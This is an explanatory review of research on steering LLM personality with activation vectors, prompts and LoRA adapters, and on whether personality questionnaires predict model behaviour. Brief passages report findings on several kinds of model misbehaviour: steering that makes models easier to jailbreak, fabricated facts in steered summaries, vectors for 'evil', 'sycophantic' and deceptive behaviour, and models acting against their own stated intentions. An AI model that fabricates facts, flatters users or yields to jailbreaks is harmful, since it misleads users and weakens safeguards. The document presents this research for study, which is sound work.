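The top of the fraction is the squared distance between the averages of the high and low sets, and the bottom is the sum of their variances. In the two-dimensional example, the averages along the vector are 3 and 1, so if each set had a variance of 0.5, the ratio would be 4. Hoppe and colleagues choose the layer with the highest ratio, excluding the first few layers, which mainly process syntax, and the last few, which focus on the next token. Like a probe, the ratio measures how easy a trait is to detect at a layer, which doesn't guarantee that steering there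 will work.

Bhandari and colleagues instead test how sensitive each layer is to steering. They add a very small amount of the vector at one layer at a time, on neutral prompts, and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. The most sensitive layer becomes the fixed layer for that trait. For each new prompt, they also find the layer that responds most strongly to it, then steer at both layers, with a weight of 0.8 on the fixed layer and 0.2 on the prompt's own. On personality questionnaires, this combination produced a wider gap between high and low settings than either layer alone. However, a large change in next-token probabilities isn't necessarily a change in the right trait, and the weights are a rule of thumb.

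Developers can also steer at many layers at once. This affects traits that the model represents at several depths, but the added vectors accumulate in the residual stream, so each one usually has to be smaller.

### Choosing the strength

If the steering strength is too low, the output doesn't visibly change. If it is too high, the model repeats itself or stops making sense. Most researchers try a range of values and keep the highest one that leaves the text readable. Bhandari and colleagues required an average fluency score of at least 3.5 out of 5, though some of their reported scores are lower, including 3.1 for Gemma 3 4B steered toward low conscientiousness.

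Hoppe and colleagues allow steering to raise perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, by up to 50% and to lower scores on standard coherence tests by up to 25%. Those limits are loose for a commercial product. Their steered answers were at most 20 tokens long, about one sentence, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the text would stay coherent over a page.

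Raising the strength doesn't always produce more of the trait. Lambert notes that the upper limit isn't well established and that, in some research, the effect shrinks beyond a certain point. Some traits hardly respond. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 53 traits at strengths up to 2.5. In an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, steering raised "hyperbolic" by 42 points on average and "impolite" by 41, but lowered "respectful" by 1.6. The model was probably already about as respectful as it could be. Exaggerated and undesirable styles increased the most because post-training had left them the most room to increase.

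Subtracting a trait's vector, by using a negative strength, doesn't always have the same effect as adding the vector for the opposite trait. Feng and colleagues' vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" had a cosine similarity of −0.843, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Subtracting the "dependable" vector lowered the dependability score from 93.5 to 68.9, which still describes a fairly dependable model, whereas adding the "careless" vector made the answers highly careless.

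### Which tokens to steer, and when

Developers usually add the vector at every token the model generates, so the effect lasts for the whole answer. The effect can also build up, because the model predicts each new token from text that includes the earlier steered tokens.

A fixed vector applies equally to every request, even when it is unsuitable. Xu and colleagues give an example in which a user asked a model steered with a happiness vector to comfort Alice, whose dog had died. The model called losing a beloved pet "a very special and joyful occasion". A prompt asking for cheerfulness would probably have done less damage, because a model can interpret an instruction based on the conversation.

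One remedy is to steer only at certain tokens. Xu and colleagues' EasySteer software can add a vector whenever a particular token appears. They used this to shorten the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that tends to overthink mathematics problems. At each break between reasoning steps, they strengthened a vector for carrying out the solution and weakened vectors for reflecting and for changing approach. The model used 40% fewer tokens on a set of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.3%. The 7B version used 13% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5%. Xu and colleagues didn't compare this with steering at every token, so the benefit of steering selectively is unclear.

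Another remedy is to vary the steering strength with the conversation. In PERSONA-FLOW, a system by Feng and colleagues, the model first predicts a strength between −2 and 2 for each Big Five trait that suits the situation. The system drops values between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds the remaining vectors while the model answers. In one test, the model played the owner of a food truck who receives an invitation while a queue is building up. The unsteered reply was composed and polite, while the steered one began "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complained about a broken generator.

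With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judges preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one in 83.4% of cases when the steering strengths could vary finely, but in only 75.2% when they were limited to −1, 0 or 1. Predicting the strengths from the whole conversation instead of the latest turn also lowered the rate, from 83.4% to 80.9%. Activation capping, a safety method, is more selective because it changes an activation only when it leaves a set range.

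### Combining several traits

To give a model several traits at once, researchers add the vectors together, each with its own strength:

$$h' = h + \sum_{i} \alpha_i v_i$$

For anyone who wants many personalities, the main attraction of steering is that a few vectors can be combined to produce them. Setting each Big Five trait to high or low gives 32 possible profiles. Fine-tuning would need a separate model for each, while steering needs five vectors, or ten if each end of a trait has its own.

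Feng and colleagues report that such sums behave predictably. They held "outgoing" at strength 1 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and varied "compassionate" from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1. Adding "inventive" and "nervous" gave scores of 87.9 and 44.8, almost the same as the scores each vector produced alone. Their side effects also added up, since the two vectors raised carelessness by 0.7 and 7.7 points separately and by 8.4 points together.

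Some combinations are less balanced. Adding the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors raised extraversion by 1.13 points on a five-point questionnaire scale, but openness by only 0.20. This may be because raw steering vectors differ in length, and the longest has the most influence on the sum. *ORBIT* (2026) found that trait vectors differ more in length than tone vectors do, especially in the early layers. Normalising the vectors before adding them removes this difference in length.

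### Why traits interfere

Steering vectors can be added without interfering with each other only if they are perpendicular, meaning their cosine similarity is zero. Suppose that in the two-dimensional model "careless" points along (1, 0) and "nervous" along (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so steering towards "nervous" at strength 1 also moves the model 0.6 towards "careless".

The numbers are realistic, because Feng and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.601 between their "nervous" and "careless" vectors. They also measured 0.751 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.635 between "outgoing" and "careless", and −0.714 between "calm" and "careless". Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. These measurements contradict Feng and colleagues' description of their trait vectors as "approximately orthogonal" (nearly perpendicular),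 as well as Lambert's restatement that similarities between different Big Five dimensions are small.

Bhandari and colleagues found a similar overlap in four other models. Three dimensions accounted for between 93% and 96% of the variation among their five trait directions, compared with no more than 75% if the five had been perpendicular and equally long. Only three directions can be perpendicular to each other in a three-dimensional space, so five that lie mostly within one must overlap.

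However, overlap between vectors doesn't translate directly into behaviour. In Feng and colleagues' test, steering towards "nervous" at strength 2 raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, a much smaller side effect than the vectors' similarity of 0.6 might suggest. This was the only strongly overlapping pair for which they reported such a test, and when they combined two traits, they used vectors that barely overlap. Combining "outgoing" with "dependable" would be a harder test, since the "outgoing" vector points partly towards carelessness.

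An obvious repair is to make the vectors perpendicular before using them. In the example, this means subtracting from "nervous" the part that points towards "careless":

$$(0.6, 0.8) - 0.6 \times (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)$$

Normalising this gives (0, 1), which no longer moves the model towards "careless". But a step of length 1 along it moves the model only 0.8 times as far towards "nervous" as the same step along the original direction, so the correction also weakens the intended trait.

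In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) forced Big Five vectors to be perpendicular and found that this could weaken steering and didn't fully stop one trait from affecting others. The vectors are perpendicular only at the layer where they are added, and later layers may mix the directions again, which would explain the remaining interference. Moving to another layer doesn't solve the problem. According to *ORBIT*, the same two vectors can be nearly perpendicular at one depth and strongly opposed at another.

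The examples used for steering sometimes make two traits hard to separate. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy, but the activations for the two traits remained mixed, probably because some texts written to show only one trait also showed the other. For example, it is hard to write a warm reply to someone's poem without some praise. A better calculation can't separate traits that always occur together in the examples, so a company that wants a warm but honest assistant would need examples of warm disagreement.

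Hoppe and colleagues identify another cause of interference when the vectors act at different layers. A probe trained on its own learns only from the unsteered model's activations. Once a vector at layer 10 has shifted the residual stream, a probe for layer 15 receives activations unlike any in its training data, and its direction may no longer match the trait. They therefore train the probes in sequence, using for each new probe a mixture of ordinary activations and activations shifted by the earlier vectors at random strengths.

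They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a target of high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism. The sequential method moved all three traits in the intended direction, whereas steering with separately trained probes produced incoherent text before any trait had moved much. Simply summing vectors did work for Feng and colleagues, but they added everything at a single layer, where no vector can disturb the input of another, and they reported sums of only two vectors at moderate strengths.

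*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts one direction from examples that already show the whole combination of traits, instead of adding vectors together. This is less convenient than mixing vectors because every new combination needs its own examples.

### Controlling individual neurons

Researchers can also adjust selected neurons, the individual units inside a layer, instead of moving the whole residual stream. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer questions first as an extravert and then as an introvert, and counted how often each neuron was active. If a neuron's two rates differed by more than ten percentage points, they labelled it an extravert or introvert neuron, depending on which role made it active more often. To make the model extraverted, they raised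 the values of the extravert neurons, raising them more where the difference in rates was larger, and kept the introvert neurons from becoming active.

*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) adjusts selected internal features in a similar way. It found that the more strongly the model showed a trait, the less well it predicted text. It adjusted one trait at a time and didn't measure the effect on the others. Working with smaller parts of the model gives finer control but hasn't eliminated interference.

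### Who can steer a model, and how fast it runs

Only the provider of a closed model, or someone running an open-weight one, can access the activations. A business that uses a closed model through an API can steer it only if the provider offers steering as a feature, perhaps with sliders like those Hoppe and colleagues propose. The same weights could then serve every customer.

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, clear personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors. In a service with personality sliders, a user who writes "be blunt" might therefore override a slider set to gentle, at least in models like the ones tested.

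Steering slows a model only slightly if the software is efficient. Adding a vector takes one addition for each number in the residual stream, which is far less computation than the multiplications inside a layer. Xu and colleagues measured the slowdown by adding EasySteer to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on a single A6000 graphics card and used vectors of zeros, so that steering took time but left the answers unchanged. The table gives speeds in tokens per second for answers of up to 2,048 tokens, with the share of the unsteered speed in brackets.

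| Steering | One request at a time | Many requests together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 58.6 (86%) | 7,244 (96%) |
| All 28 layers | 56.8 (84%) | 7,074 (94%) |
| Three vectors at all layers | 52.3 (77%) | 6,854 (91%) |

Commercial services process many requests together, so the right-hand column is more relevant to them. The worst case was a single short request with three vectors, which ran at 66% of normal speed. Older steering tools are much slower. With steering at all layers and many long requests, pyreft ran at 653 tokens per second and repeng at 317, while EasySteer was about 11 times as fast as pyreft and 22 times as fast as repeng. Steering should slow larger models proportionally less, because the number of multiplications grows much faster than the number of additions, but Xu and colleagues timed only this small model.

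Choosing the steering strengths separately for each reply takes extra time. PERSONA-FLOW added an average of 0.62 seconds to replies that took 11.24 seconds without it, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct running on an A100 graphics card.

Customers can't easily tell whether a provider steers its public models, since steering changes neither the weights nor the visible prompt. Lambert attributes the default personalities of the leading models to character training and describes steering with persona vectors as part of early research on model character. That suggests steering isn't the main way providers create those personalities, though they could still use it alongside training.

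## Which method controls personality better, and at what cost?

For most purposes, a good prompt is the best place to start. In direct comparisons, prompting usually changes a model's personality strongly and does little damage to its writing. Carefully tuned steering can match or beat prompting on traits such as extraversion, but the answers become incoherent if the steering is too strong. Light fine-tuning can be as effective as prompting, though the result depends heavily on the training examples.

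Light fine-tuning usually means low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. In simplified form:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, and $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 64, in which $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, contains only about 524,000.

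### Emotions as a test case

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compares all three methods on PsySET, a benchmark that covers emotions as well as the Big Five. It tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B.

In the simplest emotion test, the model chose its current emotion from a list. Other tests adapted experiments on human mood. For example, the model had to continue a story about a late-night text from an unknown number, or complete "ange_", which could become "anger" or "angel". A version of GPT-4o classified the emotion in each open-ended answer, and an answer counted as a success if it matched the emotion the researchers wanted.

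Banayeeanzade and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate fluency from 1 to 5. They excluded methods that averaged below 4 from further analysis because they regarded such results as damage to the model rather than emotion. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including one setting that averaged below 4.

| Method | Open-ended success | Multiple-choice success | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
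| No steering | n/a | n/a | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Plain instruction | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Few-shot prompt | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Steering at layers 16 and 17 | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Steering at all layers, strength 0.80 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| LoRA, trained on emotional text | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| LoRA, trained on preferred and rejected answers | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

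The few-shot prompt did best among the methods that passed the threshold. It told the model to act like a person feeling the emotion and added five sample statements, such as "You feel like yelling." Steering at all layers produced the right emotion more often, but the text was barely readable. A grader can recognise anger in a string of furious words that make no sense, so a high emotion score doesn't mean the text is readable. At strength 0.55, the same kind of steering left the text readable, but its success rate fell to 72.7%, below that of a plain instruction.

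How well fine-tuning worked depended on the training data. In a separate set of runs, open-ended success was 71.9% after training on neutral sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, but 5.5% after training on short descriptions of personal feelings.

Few-shot prompting also did well on the other models, with success rates of 89.5% on Llama-3.1-70B, 93.9% on Gemma-3-4B and 93.0% on Qwen3-4B. Steering at two middle layers reached 65.8% on Gemma and 71.9% on Qwen, with poor fluency on both. On the 70B model it reached 91.5%, slightly ahead of prompting, but its fluency score was 2.5, compared with 3.8 for prompting. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had switched to a cheaper, stricter grader for these tests and lowered the threshold to 2.5 to compensate. The steered 70B answers only just pass, so prompting would do better than steering if the threshold were slightly higher.

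Steering gives finer control over intensity than prompting. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues raised the steering strength, emotion increased steadily, whereas words such as "very little" had unpredictable effects in prompts. One few-shot prompt asking for very little emotion still produced a recognisable emotion 76.6% of the time, and a differently worded one did so 24.4% of the time.

To check the automated scores, five of the researchers each compared 200 pairs of answers. They also preferred few-shot prompting, followed by steering at the middle layers, but by smaller margins than in the automated scores. They agreed moderately with one another, and they weren't neutral judges because the study was their own.

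### Big Five traits

PsySET measures personality with a questionnaire, one-sentence answers to everyday situations, and essays. Prompting did best overall, but for extraversion, steering at a few middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct equalled or beat the best prompt on the situations and essays. The few-shot prompt also made nearly every answer maximally extraverted, which would be tiresome in a chatbot. The essay result is weak evidence because the classifier that scored the essays was only 60.8% accurate on yes-or-no labels.

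Fine-tuning produced strong questionnaire scores but weaker effects in the situations and essays, so the questionnaire overstated how much the model's behaviour had changed. Steering for agreeableness made the tone warmer but didn't consistently add the helpful actions the graders looked for.

Other studies are more favourable to steering vectors and fine-tuning. On PersonalityBench, a test created by Deng and colleagues, Feng and colleagues scored almost the same with steering vectors (9.60) as with fine-tuning (9.61). *Persona cartography charting language model personality* describes ten LoRA adapters trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait. All ten changed the intended trait.

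How researchers apply a direction also affects how well it controls personality. *The Steerable Self* (2026) compared three ways of steering small Llama models on the Big Five traits. Adding a mean-difference vector worked for both raising and lowering traits, and it increased trait scores by about 25% at the best layer. Steering with a probe was unreliable, and so was directional ablation, which removes the part of an activation that lies along the trait's direction.

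Sheta's *Not Neurotic Enough!*, apparently a retitled version of the same study, reports that agreeableness and extraversion responded best to steering and that neuroticism was hard to raise or lower. That ranking doesn't hold in every study. Feng and colleagues easily made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct very nervous, and steering worked poorly on agreeableness in PsySET.

### Traits are easier to steer than identities

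*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering at layer 15 with a simple prompt, "You are [persona description]", on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored how well the answers showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
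| Persona archetypes | pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak argue that steering changes dispositions but can't supply knowledge. Making a model more anxious changes how it answers almost any question. Imitating Marie Curie convincingly also requires facts about radium, Paris and her career. Her name in a prompt helps the model retrieve those facts, whereas a single vector added to every token mostly changes the style.

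The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Bas and Novak steered only one layer, and another might have worked better for public figures. Their test of different strengths also gave a different ranking, in which personality traits peaked lower than archetypes and deteriorated sooner. They don't reconcile this with the main comparison. They acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may give exaggerated traits higher scores because they are easier to detect than subtle ones.

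Steering towards a trait also reduced answer quality far more than prompting did. Across all the behaviours, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the prompted models, and 49.3 for coherence, against about 88. These averages don't separate out the personality traits, but they do mean that a personality score of 90.8 isn't evidence of useful answers, since a model asked to plan a trip might produce a very extraverted paragraph that never mentions the trip.

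### How strength affects quality

When Bas and Novak increased the steering strength from 1 to 20, trait scores usually rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, probably because the text became too garbled to express the trait.

Relevance and coherence fell as the strength increased, without first rising to a peak. The strength that gives the highest trait score is therefore usually too high for a product, so developers have to accept a somewhat weaker trait to get better answers.

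Vectors built from more examples can work better at high strengths. With a "vegan" persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from more examples kept improving as the strength rose. Bas and Novak suggest that averaging over more examples removes noise from the vector. They found almost no correlation between how strongly the positive and negative examples differed and how well the vector worked, so developers can't use that difference to predict success.

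Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering on longer text. They had 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers while steering the topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level of the summaries. As the steering strength rose, the summaries deteriorated. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, then repeated words associated with it.

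The first stage is more dangerous because the text still reads well. A summary steered towards optimism might report a recovery that isn't in the article. Steering for sentiment caused more invented facts than steering for reading level, probably because making a summary happier often means changing the events, not just the wording. By that reasoning, steering for cheerfulness is riskier than steering for informality, but Braun and colleagues didn't test personality traits.

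Even with normalised vectors, the useful strength varies widely between models. In PsySET, useful strengths at the middle layers were 3 to 9 for Llama-3.1-70B, 20 to 40 for Qwen3-4B and 1,000 to 1,800 for Gemma-3-4B. A setting that works in one model could do nothing in another or destroy its output.

In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let developers request a trait score instead of choosing a steering strength. They train a small network that turns a written description of the trait into a change to the language model's activations, leaving the model's own weights fixed. They measure the trait at several strengths of this change and use the results to find the strength for a requested score. To reach a score of 60 out of 100, one version for Qwen3-8B needed a strength of 1.22 for "evil", 0.87 for "sycophantic" and 0.61 for "hallucinating".

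On new questions, the average scores missed their targets by 4.7 to 6.2 points, depending on the model. That counts only the targets the system could reach, 14 to 22 of the 28 for each model. Quality was harder to guarantee. Jin and colleagues chose strengths that kept average coherence at 75 or more on one set of questions, but with Llama-3.1-8B only one of three traits stayed above that level on a second set. A developer who tunes the strength on a few prompts could easily miss the same problem.

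### Knowledge, reasoning and bias

In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how personality changes affect a model's other abilities, since a fluent answer can still be wrong. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GAIA, a set of practical reasoning tasks for AI assistants. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-2B-IT, averaged over the five traits.

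| Method | Gain in trait score (scale 0 to 1) | Change in MMLU accuracy | Change in GAIA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | +0.69 | −7 points | +8 points |
| Steering | +0.39 | −26 points | −7 points |
| LoRA fine-tuning | +0.74 | −7 points | −6 points |

In Handa and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, steering had the weakest effect on personality and reduced knowledge by far the most, although they describe it as a middle ground between prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting and fine-tuning lowered MMLU accuracy by the same amount on average, only one or two points. Handa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning harms ability more than prompting does.

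Steering towards agreeableness reduced MMLU accuracy by 45 points. Each question has four options, so a model that began below 70% would fall below the 25% expected from random guessing. That suggests the steered model had stopped giving usable answers rather than lost knowledge. Weaker steering might have avoided much of the loss.

They also used BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering ambiguous questions about people. Prompts changed Gemma's bias score by no more than 7.3 points. Steering towards agreeableness or neuroticism moved it 29.7 points towards answers that contradict stereotypes, while steering towards conscientiousness moved it 22.1 points towards stereotypes. Fine-tuning also caused large shifts, including one of 22.3 points towards stereotypes for openness.

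Handa and colleagues ran each benchmark only once, on a subset of its questions, so the small differences could be noise. The trait scores may also favour fine-tuning, because the classifier that produced them came from the same earlier project as the training data. Bhandari and colleagues report that choosing layers carefully lets them steer the Big Five without harming fluency or general ability. Some of their fluency scores were low, but their results at least show that the heavy losses on Gemma-2-2B aren't inevitable.

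### Side effects of joy, anger and agreeableness

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested steered versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TrustLLM, which measures truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. Steering toward joy made the model less aware of privacy, more likely to take sides when it should have stayed neutral, and easier to talk into answering harmful requests.

Making the model joyful also made it worse at correcting false assumptions. When a question wrongly stated that Apple had developed the first smartphone, the ordinary model named the IBM Simon, while the joyful model wrote that it was excited and invented a "Motorola DynaMichie".

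Anger made the model's language more toxic, though TrustLLM measures toxicity only after a prompt designed to bypass the model's safeguards. Anger also made the model less likely to leak private information. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suspect this is because angry answers are shorter and more often refusals, in which case the model hasn't become better at recognising what is private.

Changing individual traits also had side effects. Vectors for agreeableness made the model more likely to agree with stereotypes, and vectors for conscientiousness reduced toxicity. Prompts for openness improved privacy awareness. Fine-tuning for neuroticism made the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass its safety training.

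Some of the apparent harm comes from the grading. In one case, a joyful model correctly challenged a misconception but wrote so much about happy experiences after the fall of the Berlin Wall that the grader marked the answer wrong. Software that accepted only "yes" or "no" also rejected valid answers when an emotional model added an explanation. These formatting failures could break a company's own software, but they aren't evidence of worse ethics or more bias.

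### Why the studies disagree

*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026), which shares two authors with PsySET, later reached the opposite conclusion about prompting and steering. It tested 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On open-ended questions about the Big Five, steering with mean-difference vectors beat an established personality prompt in 11 of the 14 models.

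The main change was in how they searched for the right strength. They measured it in units of half the distance between the average activations for high-trait and low-trait examples:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}}}{2}$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, this vector is (1, 0), and a strength of 1 moves the activation from the midpoint, (2, 1), to the high-trait average, (3, 1). This scaling gives a strength value a similar meaning in every layer and model. Blas and colleagues then raised the strength step by step until the text stopped being fluent, instead of trying a few fixed values that might all be too weak.

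The score adds the effects of raising and lowering a trait. A method with no effect scores 6, and a perfect one scores 10. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 9.1 with steering and 8.7 with the prompt. The prompt worked clearly better on Gemma 3 27B, scoring 9.0 against 7.5 for steering, and steering hardly worked on Gemma 3 1B.

The comparison gives steering some advantages. Blas and colleagues searched many layers and strengths for the best steering setting but used a fixed recipe for the prompt. The answers began with "I would" and ran to no more than 64 tokens, so the text had little room to deteriorate. They decided when to stop the search with a classifier trained to recognise acceptable sentences, which can accept a sentence that is irrelevant or false. In their example of fluent steering, a vector for sadism turned an essay on *Finding Nemo* into an account of a father who enjoys his son's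 suffering.

Other disagreements arise because studies test different behaviours. Steering looks effective for extraversion, which affects the tone of almost every sentence, but poor for a Marie Curie persona. Results also depend on scoring, because a method can do well on a questionnaire and badly on written answers.

Studies also differ in how they account for poor text quality. PsySET sets a minimum fluency, while Bas and Novak report trait scores and coherence separately. Jin and colleagues' results show how much a minimum can affect trait scores. When they required an average coherence of at least 75, a mean-difference vector in Qwen3-8B reached 98.7 for "hallucinating" but only 3.3 for "evil". Their own trained network reached 71.5 for "evil", so the model could express that trait coherently, but adding a fixed vector wasn't a good way to elicit it.

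### Using a prompt and a vector together

Providers can use a prompt and a steering vector together. Blas and colleagues found that the combination beat either method alone in 13 of their 14 models. Braun and colleagues found the same for summaries. With Gemma 3 12B, the combination changed sentiment about as much at strength 0.5 as steering alone did at around 1.5, so a provider could use a weaker vector and damage the text less. This works when the prompt and vector push in the same direction. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that the prompt had the stronger effect when they conflicted.

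It is less clear how much steering would add to today's most capable models, because these studies steered only open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. Braun and colleagues found that steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models but equal control in larger ones, because prompting improved more with size. However, Blas and colleagues still found an advantage for steering in two of their three largest models.

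Stronger control also makes unwanted behaviour easier to produce. In Braun and colleagues' tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, combining a prompt with moderate steering made the summaries much more toxic, though neither did so alone.

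## Does a model that tests differently also act differently?

Researchers usually measure a personality change with a questionnaire, but a model can answer one differently and still make much the same choices.

A personality prompt can nearly supply the answers to a personality questionnaire. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), a prompt for low conscientiousness includes a self-description that begins "I'm very unsure, very messy, very irresponsible" and ends with "very careless". *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) uses a questionnaire that includes the statement "Can be kind of careless". A model given that prompt could agree with the statement just by copying, as BERT and GPT-2 partly did in Caron and Srivastava's experiment. Its agreement would therefore be poor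 evidence that it would overlook an error in a spreadsheet.

The opposed texts that Weng and colleagues used look very much like questionnaire items, so a steering vector built from them might also change mainly how a model describes itself.

### Which checks the questionnaires pass

Psychologists first check internal consistency, which means that answers to different statements about the same trait should go together. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha:

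$$\alpha_C = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of statements, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to statement $i$, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the total score. When the answers rise and fall together, the total varies far more than the separate answers, and alpha approaches 1.

Scores from two questionnaires should correlate when they measure the same trait, and correlate less when they measure different traits. Serapio-García and colleagues required the same-trait correlation to be higher by at least 0.40. The table compares two Google models of the same size, one without post-training and one with it.

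| Check | PaLM 62B (base) | Flan-PaLM 62B (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency (alpha) | −0.55 to 0.67 | Mid to high 0.90s on average |
| Correlation between matching traits | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Gap between matching and different traits | −0.24 | 0.41 |

GPT-4o also passed, with a gap of 0.48. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 0.28, so its answers didn't separate the five traits well.

The hardest check is whether the scores predict anything outside the questionnaire. Serapio-García and colleagues first compared them with 11 other tests, on subjects such as aggression and creativity. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with the importance it gave to achievement, a link psychologists also find in people. But these tests were questionnaires too, so a model could pass them by reproducing how people usually describe a conscientious person.

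Serapio-García and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4o, write social media posts under 2,250 personality prompts. Separate software estimated the personality shown in the posts. Its estimates correlated with the models' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

This is good evidence that the prompts change how a model writes. It is weaker evidence about the questionnaire, because the same prompt produced both the answers and the posts. A model told to be "extremely cheerful" will probably seem cheerful in both. The prompts also covered each trait from one extreme to the other, which tends to produce higher correlations than the smaller differences between ordinary people. Writing a cheerful post also involves little decision-making, so it is a weak test of how a model acts.

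The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, makes the limited claim that the measurements are reliable and valid in some models "under specific prompting configurations". In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García describes the method as a way to test how well an evaluation "can predict behaviour in the real world".

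### How stable the scores are

Changing the order of the questions can change the result. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave open-weight models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on darker traits such as narcissism, in 250 random orders. The models always picked the most probable token, so the variation came from the question order rather than chance. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. In a comparison that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning before answering usually made the answers vary more.

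*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports, by contrast, that personality questionnaires give very stable scores across repeated runs and temperature settings (which control how random a model's choice of words is). Both results can be right, because repeating an identical questionnaire reveals only random variation, while reordering it reveals whether the answers depend on the order, which shouldn't matter. A trait score also averages many answers, which hides some of the variation in each one.

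### Self-reports and behaviour in the same model

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires about the Big Five and self-control. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game that measures risk-taking, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had each model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion.

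Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction psychologists would expect in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Personality prompts had little reliable effect on behavior. Han and colleagues could easily tell from a model's questionnaire answers whether it had been prompted to be agreeable, but its sycophancy gave only weak and inconsistent clues. A prompt for self-control likewise had no reliable effect on how models played the card game.

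The Big Five may have been the wrong predictor, because broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour even in people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about the behaviour itself. A statement might read "I intend to flip cards carefully" instead of "I see myself as someone who is cautious". When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, compared with at most 0.07 for the best Big Five traits. The correlation ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had said.

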